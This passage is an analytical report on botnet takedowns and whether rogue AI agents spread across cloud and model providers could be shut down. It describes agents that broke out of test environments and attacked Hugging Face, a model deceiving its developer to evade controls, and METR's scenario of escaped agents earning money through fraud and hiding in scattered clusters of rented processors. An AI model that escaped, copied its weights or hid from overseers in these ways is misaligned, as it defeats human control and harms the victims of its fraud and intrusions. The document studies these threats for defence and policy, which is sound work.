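This left no room for mistakes, because the operators could use one overlooked name to reach any infected machine that was switched on. The group made two small errors in March, and the operators upgraded nearly a million machines to a new version.

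From 1 April the new version generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them country-specific. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to cooperate, and largely succeeded. Each machine now tried only 500 of the names a day, so if the group failed to block one name, the operators could use it to reach about 1% of the machines that day, or 10,000 out of a million. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one machine to another, so the operators no longer needed to reach many machines through a name. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were mainly meant to keep the group busy.

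In the second week of April, machines with the new version installed a program that sold fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people bought it, according to Asghari and colleagues. The operators did little else with the network and eventually abandoned it. The working group had blocked their access to most of its machines, though the publicity may also have frightened them off.

Cleaning up the machines infected with Conficker went badly. Almost a million were still infected in 2014, and Asghari and colleagues found no sign that national clean-up centres had helped. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP computers. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth contacting customers about. But these machines were also infected with other malware, including Gameover Zeus in some cases.

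### Taking over a peer-to-peer network

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and gets its commands from them, so defenders can't cut off the network by seizing one domain name. Gameover Zeus worked this way. It stole banking logins from between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. If a machine couldn't reach any machine on its list, it used generated domain names instead. Defenders had to take over both channels at the same time, because the operators could have used either one to repair the other.

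Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on 7 May 2014, Lincoln Daily News reported. At the end of May, the FBI and several security companies changed the infected machines' lists so that the machines would communicate only with the defenders' servers. Court orders let the FBI redirect the machines' requests for instructions and collect the addresses they came from.

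In July the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all active machines were connecting only to the substitute server. CRN's *DOJ* reports 200,407 infected machines in early June and 137,863 on 7 July. At that rate the number would halve about every two months, far faster than Conficker's did. Owners probably had more reason to remove a program that emptied bank accounts.

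The gang had already started again. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* describes a new version of Gameover Zeus that researchers saw in a spam email on 10 July. It relied on 1,000 generated domain names a day and on a fast-flux network rented from another group. The researchers sinkholed one of the domains and counted 177 infected machines in 12 hours. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports that the new botnet grew steadily until 25 July. The defenders kept control of the old network. US prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it, but nobody has arrested him.

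### Seizing Avalanche, then seizing it again

Avalanche, the double-flux network mentioned earlier, was a platform that many criminal groups used to spread and control malware. Authorities from 30 countries jointly dismantled it on 30 November 2016, after more than four years of investigation. INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) lists five arrests, 39 seized servers and more than 800,000 domains seized, blocked or sinkholed. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices.

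The Avalanche malware kept generating new domain names, so investigators had to repeat the takedown in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Each time, they had to avoid blocking legitimate sites whose names matched. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* describes a program that sorted the names with 97.6% accuracy and would have saved investigators about 77% of the manual work in 2019. Because the program still made some mistakes, people had to check the doubtful names.

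Three years after the Avalanche takedown, the sinkhole was still receiving connections from about 1.6 million addresses a day, including victims of a related botnet, Andromeda. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* calls the clean-up "disappointingly slow". It also reports that the defenders temporarily lost one of their domains in late 2018 because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia. The criminals did not regain the platform, even though a Ukrainian court released its alleged leader within days of his arrest and police did not catch him again until 2018.

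### TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot

The October 2020 campaign against TrickBot mostly targeted its servers and left working malware on most of the infected machines. TrickBot had infected more than a million computers since 2016, and ransomware gangs often used it to break in. Microsoft obtained a US court order against its servers, and US Cyber Command reportedly interfered with the botnet separately. Within about a week, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, but 59 of the 128 were new ones that the operators had tried to add during that week. TrickBot was active again within weeks, and its operators abandoned it only in 2022, when they moved on to other malware.

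Emotet, another botnet that sold access to infected computers, lost hundreds of servers in January 2021. This time police controlled the channel that delivered updates to about 1.6 million computers, and German police used it to send a file that would remove Emotet on 25 April. The removal worked, but in November machines infected with TrickBot began to install a new version of Emotet, and the operators rebuilt their network from there.

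In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, which had infected over 700,000 computers. They directed the infected machines to download a file that uninstalled the malware. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports that the authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign that December.

| Botnet | Main action | Did the operators regain the old network? | Did they build a new one? |
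|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi, 2008 | Registered fallback names for two weeks | Yes | No need |
| Conficker, 2009 | Blocked generated names worldwide | A small part, for a while | No |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Took over the peer-to-peer network and the fallback names | No | Yes, after six weeks |
| Avalanche, 2016 | Seized servers and domains, then new domains each year | No | Not under that name |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Disabled most of the servers | They never fully lost it | No need |
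| Emotet, 2021 | Seized servers and removed the malware | No | Yes, after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Seized servers and removed the malware | No | Yes, after less than four months |

### What has returned since Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have repeatedly targeted this kind of malware in a campaign called Operation Endgame. Fortune (2024) reported that the first phase led to four arrests, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains. Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* reports that a year later the authorities took down about 300 servers, neutralised 650 domains and issued 20 arrest warrants. For November 2025, heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* puts the figure at 1,025 servers.

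The second phase of Operation Endgame went after new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Its targets included TrickBot and Qakbot, both subjects of earlier takedowns. Godinho (2025) reported at a botnet conference that SmokeLoader, a target in 2024, had a new fast-flux domain by 16 May 2025. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, returned with a new version that November.

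The campaign targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, twice in 2026. The June operation also targeted the malware networks SocGholish and Amadey and recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, investigators dismantled another 102 StealC servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The June operation may have missed some of these servers, so the number doesn't show how much the operators had rebuilt.

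The November 2026 operation took down 235 servers in all. Its other targets were CastleRAT, which lets attackers control computers remotely, and Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. It is too early to know whether either will return. The number of servers taken down is a poor guide to this, since TrickBot survived losing 94% of its known servers. The recovered logins may be more useful, because victims can change stolen passwords even if the malware comes back.

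Badbox, a botnet of cheap Android devices, also grew after its takedown. Germany sinkholed its control servers in December 2024, and researchers described a successor, Badbox 2.0, in March 2025. Shadowserver has since sinkholed nearly 3 million devices, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Many such devices come with the malware already installed, so their owners may have no clean software to restore.

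### Which powers do defenders use?

Police usually take a server or domain with a seizure warrant, after persuading a judge that criminals are using it. An American company runs the .com registry, so a US court can order the seizure of a .com name wherever its owner lives. To seize a name under another country's domain ending, police need that country's help.

Companies can use civil courts instead. Microsoft pioneered this in 2010 against the Waledac spam botnet. Microsoft sues the unknown operators for harming its customers and misusing its trademarks, and asks the judge for an order before they know about the case. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) observed that more and more private companies were acting against botnets on their own. A civil order can be much faster than a criminal investigation, but the judge hears only one side. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained control of 23 domains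 belonging to No-IP, a company whose free addresses criminals were abusing. The seizure also cut off many of No-IP's honest customers. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later settled.

Civil orders don't keep operators away for good either. In May 2025 Microsoft used one against Lumma, another password stealer, and took about 2,300 domains. The security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was close to its earlier level by July.

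Investigators can also seek a warrant to access infected computers remotely. Until December 2016, US judges could generally approve searches only in their own districts, which was impractical for a botnet with victims in every district. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge authorise remote access to infected computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but may do so afterwards.

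Lawyers and privacy groups disagree about whether this should include changing software on a victim's computer. The rule mentions searching computers and seizing or copying information, and says nothing about deleting it. The government treats removing malware as a form of seizure. In practice, the authorities have gone a little further over time:

- In 2011 the FBI ordered machines infected with Coreflood to stop running it, but asked owners for written consent before removing it.
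- In the Gameover Zeus case it redirected the machines' traffic and, according to the Justice Department, did not access the contents of any victim's computer.
- In 2021 it deleted intruders' access programs from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without asking their owners first.
- In November 2026 it removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, with a court's authorisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

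Opponents say that even a well-tested removal file could crash a machine that somebody depends on, such as a hospital computer. It may also destroy evidence, and an owner who never hears about the infection won't look for whatever else the intruder installed. The Emotet file went to computers in countries whose courts had not approved it. German police set it to act three months after the takedown, which gave owners some time to investigate.

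Supporters of removing malware remotely can point to Conficker, where relying on owners to clean their machines left almost a million infected after six years. Their argument seems the stronger one when the removal file deletes only the malware, someone independent has tested it, and the authorities tell the owners afterwards. But removal protects only existing victims, and it did not stop the operators of Emotet or Qakbot from finding new ones.

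### Measuring takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of how long a takedown lasts come from a related business, booters, which are websites where anybody can pay a few dollars to flood another site with traffic and knock it offline. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which searched .com, .net and .org names for booters, found that many others remained. The number of attacks recovered within weeks of the seizure.

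A much larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then working. It seized 13 more domains in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared several independent records of attacks before and after the seizures. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, so they also had the visitor logs from the seized sites.

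| Record of attacks | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after the first wave | Drop after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AMPPOT, another decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a security company, for the type of attack booters use most | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| The booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

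The last column converts the coefficients in Vu and colleagues' statistical models into percentages. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for HOPSCOTCH runs from 3% to 62%. Attacks can also fall around Christmas without any takedown, so the police may have caused less of the drop than the table suggests. In every record, the effect was gone within about six weeks. None shows a statistically significant drop after the second wave.

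More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new names, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The police had mostly taken domain names, which a booter's owner can replace for a few dollars, and some owners had bought spares in advance. Two big booters that together accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks survived both waves, so even shutting down all the others could not have cut attacks by more than half.

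The operation did hurt the individual sites: their new domains drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and some operators left the business. Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier British campaign aimed at customers instead. The National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the six-month campaign while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

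### Three explanations, and how well they fit

People who write about failed takedowns usually blame operators who remained free, a fallback channel that defenders missed, or victims who never updated their computers.

The people behind Gameover Zeus, Emotet and Qakbot were able to build new networks because they remained free. They had lost their machines but kept their skills, contacts and probably some money. Operators who remain free don't always rebuild, though. Conficker's operators abandoned their network, and Avalanche stayed down while its alleged leader was at large. Arresting a few people may not be enough to stop a botnet, because TrickBot continued for months after two of its developers were in custody.

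Operators can regain their old network through a fallback channel that defenders missed. This explains what happened with Srizbi, TrickBot and the part of Conficker that could update itself from machine to machine. Gameover Zeus is the best evidence from a takedown that lasted, because defenders closed both of its channels together and the old network never came back. Emotet's operators had another group's botnet as their fallback. More than six months after police removed Emotet from its victims' computers, they could still use TrickBot's machines to start again.

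Unpatched computers have little effect on whether operators return after a takedown. Conficker had the most infected machines and the least successful clean-up, yet nobody took control of it again. Emotet and Qakbot spread mainly through emails that tricked people into opening a file, so their operators didn't need previously infected computers or a particular software flaw. Unpatched computers matter far more when malware spreads by itself.

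These are famous cases, picked here because they worked differently from one another, so they can't show how often takedowns succeed in general.

### When there is nobody to arrest

Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, has kept going without any visible operator. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it on, and the devices find each other through a peer-to-peer network. In 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to shut it down. About two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022.

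A typical infection lasted about ten hours, though the average was two days. Mozi must therefore infect thousands of devices every day to keep the total steady, many of them probably for the second or third time after a restart. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, and the newest flaw it used dated from 2022, so arresting its creators now would not remove any infections.

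Almost 97% of the devices in the Mozi botnet had at some time listed at least one of the same 710 long-lived devices, which hold the network together. Removing those 710 might break up the network, though nobody has tried. The other devices could still infect their neighbours.

A worm driven by an AI agent could last longer than Mozi, because it could look for new flaws when the old ones ran out. But Mozi survives on cheap, unmaintained devices that could not run a large model.

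If an agent has no human operator, there is no one to arrest, and warnings and sanctions would not deter it. If a person is behind the agent, as in the furniture wholesaler's case, police can still look for that person, but Bogachev's case shows how long a suspect can stay out of reach. The lesson about fallback channels applies in both situations. When OpenAI replaced its package server in July 2026 but left the model in use, the agents were back on the internet within two days.

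Emotet's operators took ten months to return, and Qakbot's took less than four. They had to prepare new malware, find servers and trick thousands of people into opening attachments. An agent that still has a model, a working account and a copy of its notes could probably start again within minutes, so defenders should not count on having months to repair whatever let it in.

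## Can agent activity spread over many providers be shut down completely?

Whether such activity can be shut down completely depends mainly on who has the model's weights. A developer can stop every session of a model that runs only on its own servers. If copied harnesses call a provider's model, the provider can cut them off account by account. If an agent runs on copied or openly published weights, nobody can switch off all the copies at once or prove that the last one is gone. Defenders could still keep such agents few, slow and short of money, but researchers disagree about how few.

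### Who can switch off what

The developer has the most control over hosted sessions. If it stops serving the model, as OpenAI eventually did in July, every session ends, no matter how many clouds the sandboxes run on.

When a harness is copied, the model provider has the most control over it, because it can close the account and look for other accounts that send similar instructions. The operator can still switch providers, but only a few companies offer the strongest models. If those companies agreed to share warnings, the operator would be left with much weaker models. The main gap is open-weight models, because a harness that can fall back on one running on rented processors no longer needs a model provider.

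Copied weights can't all be shut down from one place, so each cloud company or owner has to remove the copies on its own machines. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, pointed out in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that some of them may not know an agent is there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no party has the authority to make all these companies and owners act. It adds that the copies' actions may still be traceable to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even if that organisation believes it has shut the agent down.

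Proving that a model is gone is harder still. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training a large model already involves many copies on different processors, developers save more copies along the way, and even a terabyte of weights fits on a cheap disk. A developer that had deleted everything still couldn't prove it to a suspicious government. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the difficulty of proving deletion doesn't depend on that view.

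### What copied weights still need

Stored model weights do nothing until somebody runs them on processors. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, according to Barnett, but running it takes only a few. The table gives rough costs, assuming one byte per parameter, 80 gigabytes of memory per processor and rent of $2.50 per processor-hour.

| Model | Processors needed | Rent for a year |
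|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, the largest Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests | 2 | $44,000 |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 16 | $350,000 |
| A model with 10 trillion parameters | 160, including some working memory | $3.5 million |

One installation can serve many agents, which lowers the cost per agent. But someone still has to pay the $350,000, which is a lot for an agent with no legal identity or bank account. An agent that steals processors avoids the rent, but the processors' owner may notice.

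Copying the weights also creates traffic. A terabyte takes over two hours to move over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a cloud provider can see a transfer that size even if it can't read the contents. Running the model creates much less traffic. Even a model split across 20 servers could probably run over ordinary data-centre connections, so defenders are most likely to notice the traffic while the weights are being copied.

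The agent then has to keep its machines running. Accounts expire, disks fail, and providers change their software and ask for new payment details. A person can usually fix these problems in an afternoon, and an agent increasingly can too. But each problem may put the agent in contact with someone who asks questions.

### METR's argument about hidden clusters

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined whether AI agents that had escaped human control could grow into a large population, and found no decisive barrier to this.

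The argument starts with model weights that somebody has published or stolen, or that an agent has copied out itself. The agents would then earn money, for instance through business email fraud. Taking 5% of what criminals make that way would give them hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which they could use to rent or buy processors through shell companies, or to buy gaming processors in shops. They would divide themselves into many small groups on hidden clusters of machines that have little connection to one another. If they did this competently, the authorities would find it impractical to shut most of them down, because finding one cluster would give few clues to the next.

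Researchers have disagreed about how large a population of rogue agents could become. The size matters because a few hundred agents hiding in rented offices would be a nuisance for the police, while millions could threaten governments. A cautious version of the argument is that agents with roughly human abilities would be hard to eliminate completely, as some hacker groups and insurgencies have been, even if they could not rival the computing power of large companies.

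METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than some others. A model capable of all this would probably be dangerous sooner in other ways, such as if criminals used it or if it ran inside the company that built it, where it would have far more processors and wouldn't have to hide.

Defenders' best argument is that agents find it harder to hide as they grow. Fraud large enough to pay for thousands of processors creates thousands of victims, payments and complaints, and agents that stay quiet enough to avoid this can't afford much computing power. Even if defenders can't stop the fraud, they can make it harder to spend the proceeds on processors. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that very few factories make the chips. If governments tracked new chips, hidden clusters would fall further behind every year.

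That reply is convincing for large populations of agents but much less so for small ones. Some companies rent out servers with eight processors without checking customers' identities, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Defenders could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's computing power, but finding every group that needs only two processors would be harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett wrote with two colleagues, similarly calls shutting down an AI in data centres relatively straightforward but says that tracking down copies on personal computers or a botnet might be impossible.

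### What the events of 2026 changed

METR had to assume that agents would be able to break into machines, set up copies of themselves and work together. Tests and incidents have since shown agents doing each of these things separately. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The same month, according to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

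Other experts gave a less dramatic explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called it negligence. They have a point about the cause, but a copied agent would be just as hard to remove however it had escaped.

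*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. The July agents did not fully escape, because they depended on OpenAI's servers throughout. The events of 2026 therefore made the start of METR's scenario much more believable, but provided almost no evidence about hidden clusters. Nobody has reported finding one, but that would also be true if such clusters existed and were well hidden.

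### A model of growth and removal

A little arithmetic shows why nearly complete removal may not last. Suppose each copy of an agent makes 0.5 new copies an hour, or one every two hours, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.6 an hour, so that a copy lasts an hour and 40 minutes on average. The number of copies after *t* hours is then, on average:

**copies = starting number × e^((0.5 − 0.6) × t)**

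The population shrinks by about 10% an hour, so 1,000 copies fall to one in 69 hours. If the defenders then stop, the remaining copy multiplies back to 1,000 in about 14 hours.

| Removal rate per hour | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | They grow to a million in 69 hours |
| 0.5 | They stay at about 1,000 on average |
| 0.6 | They fall to one in 69 hours |
| 1.0 | They fall to one in 14 hours |
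| 2.0 | They fall to one in under 5 hours |

Near the break-even point, a small difference in the removal rate determines whether the outbreak ends. Defenders who remove copies at 0.4 an hour end up with a million copies, while those who remove them at 0.6 an hour end up with one.

The average of one copy after 69 hours is also a little misleading, because if each copy multiplies or disappears at random, there is about an 85% chance that none are left by then and a 15% chance that several are. To be 99% sure that all of them are gone, the defenders have to keep going until about hour 97, more than a day after they expect to be finished. They should keep watching for longer than that.

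A single large sweep has the same weakness. If it removes 99% of 1,000 copies and nobody follows up, the remaining ten grow back to 1,000 in nine hours. Removing 99.9% delays that recovery by less than five hours. By comparison, the Emotet botnet took ten months to return after its takedown.

Defenders also have to act everywhere at once. Suppose the 1,000 copies are split equally between two clouds and stay where they are. If one provider removes copies at a rate of 1.2 an hour and the other does nothing, the average removal rate starts at the same 0.6. After ten hours, the active provider has probably removed all its copies, but the idle provider has about 74,000. If both had removed copies at a rate of 0.6 an hour, only about 370 would be left in total. In practice, the idle provider's copies would also spread back to the other cloud.

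Speed also matters because human responders can remove only as many copies as they have time for, not a fixed share of them. Suppose they can remove 300 an hour, and each copy produces a new one every two hours on average. An outbreak of fewer than 600 copies will shrink, because it produces fewer than 300 new ones an hour. A larger outbreak will keep growing, so a delay of a few hours may leave a team unable to stop an outbreak it could have handled earlier.

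These figures assume that every copy multiplies at the same constant rate, that defenders are equally likely to find any copy, and that there are always more machines to use. The growth rate of 0.5 an hour is deliberately fast for agents that have to find their own targets. Real copies would run short of processors, which would help defenders. But defenders would find the careless copies first, so the removal rate would probably fall as the outbreak shrank.

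Agents that need one another may be easier to shut down completely. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a minimum population for takeoff. Similarly, animals that hunt or breed in groups can die out once too few are left. If agents relied on sharing stolen logins or processors, defenders might only have to reduce their number below the minimum. This would not work against agents that can each do everything alone.

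The break-even point also applies to agents that start other agents with permission. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) considers a system that approves or refuses each request to start a new agent. If every agent makes six requests, the system has to approve fewer than one in six, or the population may grow without limit. Refusing half of the requests still lets each agent start three more, which triples the population each generation. At that rate, simulated populations that escaped reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. A fixed limit on the total number of agents works better, and a cloud provider can set one for each account.

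### Electromagnetic pulses and switching off the internet

If a dangerous AI had spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed an imminent catastrophic threat and considered only methods that could reach the whole world and that the US might use alone at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

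One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics below. The peak field of about 50,000 volts per metre would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. A burst below about 100 kilometres produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

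Such an attack would wreck power grids that people need, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover. It would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and other nuclear powers might respond as if it were one. Vermeer notes that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those data centres instead.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which he considers in three forms:

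- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The US would need control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and many are foreign.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them are based in the US. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses and avoid lookups altogether.
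- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes through private links and satellites.

Any of these might slow an AI's spread, but none would remove a copy already running. They would also cut defenders off from the network they need to coordinate a clean-up. In the growth model, a shutdown might lower the rate of new copies but could lower the removal rate just as much.

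The last option is specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the processors a rogue AI needs, and a hunter/killer AI that would find and delete it. A hunter/killer AI would be a more adaptable version of the removal file that German police sent to Emotet's victims. It could use data centres, while its target would have to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet. A hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might also be hard to control, and defenders could then have to chase both programs.

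All three options are meant for an extreme case. Against a few hundred agents on rented machines, they would do far more damage than the agents themselves. Vermeer deliberately left out the smaller steps most responders would use, such as isolating part of a network. His conclusion that governments should plan with partners in advance also applies to small outbreaks, because those are the ones that planning might end.

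### An exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through systems worldwide.

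The participants' decisions depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out cooperation they needed a week later. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

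They did find some steps worth taking no matter who was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that intruders might have taken over. They also wanted a way to identify an agent's origin quickly, communications that didn't rely on compromised networks, and a channel to China set up before any crisis. China's government may be open to such a channel. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee made preventing loss of control one of the principles of its AI safety framework in 2025.

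Four runs with about 50 participants, two thirds of them analysts rather than officials, are not enough to predict what a government would do. But the July attack supports the point about attribution. If the victim had been a power company at a time of international tension, officials might have blamed a foreign state in the days before OpenAI came forward.

Attribution matters less to a cloud provider revoking a stolen key than to a government whose response could harm somebody innocent.

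Officials also need to know when an incident counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no shared criteria for detecting a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It recommends agreeing on definitions, holding regular drills, tracking computing resources and protecting whistleblowers.

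The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that could fill part of this gap. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. The Hugging Face attack caused measurable harm but began in a test and lasted only days, so people could reasonably disagree about its level, and it would be better to discuss this before the next attack than during it.

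### Who has to report, and to whom

Lawmakers have begun to require reports from AI developers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act both mention loss of control.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights, and ten for a death. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, almost two weeks after the agents got in. OpenAI had already told the public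 by then.

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But loss of control and theft of model weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. An agent could copy a leading model to servers in five countries without meeting either part of the definition, as long as nobody was hurt.

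The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify, but lawyers could dispute almost every one of these conditions. It is also uncertain how far the AI Act applies, because it exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased.

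Both laws put the main duty on the developer, who may know the least when weights have been copied. A company whose open-weight model is running in a stolen account has no logs of it. The cloud provider has logs, but neither law requires it to report a customer's rogue agent. Separate EU cybersecurity rules cover significant incidents affecting a provider's own service, which wouldn't normally include a customer renting two processors. SB 53 does let members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report.

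The reports also go to governments, not to the companies that would have to act. California exempts them from its public records law. This exemption protects trade secrets, but it means that other providers may never see the details they need to search their own machines. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. Logs of small incidents could reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt, while the legal definitions largely prevent the reports to governments from doing so.

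Neither law requires companies to practise a joint shutdown or specifies who would lead one. In the furniture wholesaler's case, neither would oblige any of the five companies involved to warn the others. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but only the copies they controlled. The large cloud and model providers could go further voluntarily by agreeing on emergency contacts, a common format for describing an agent, and a time at which they would all act.
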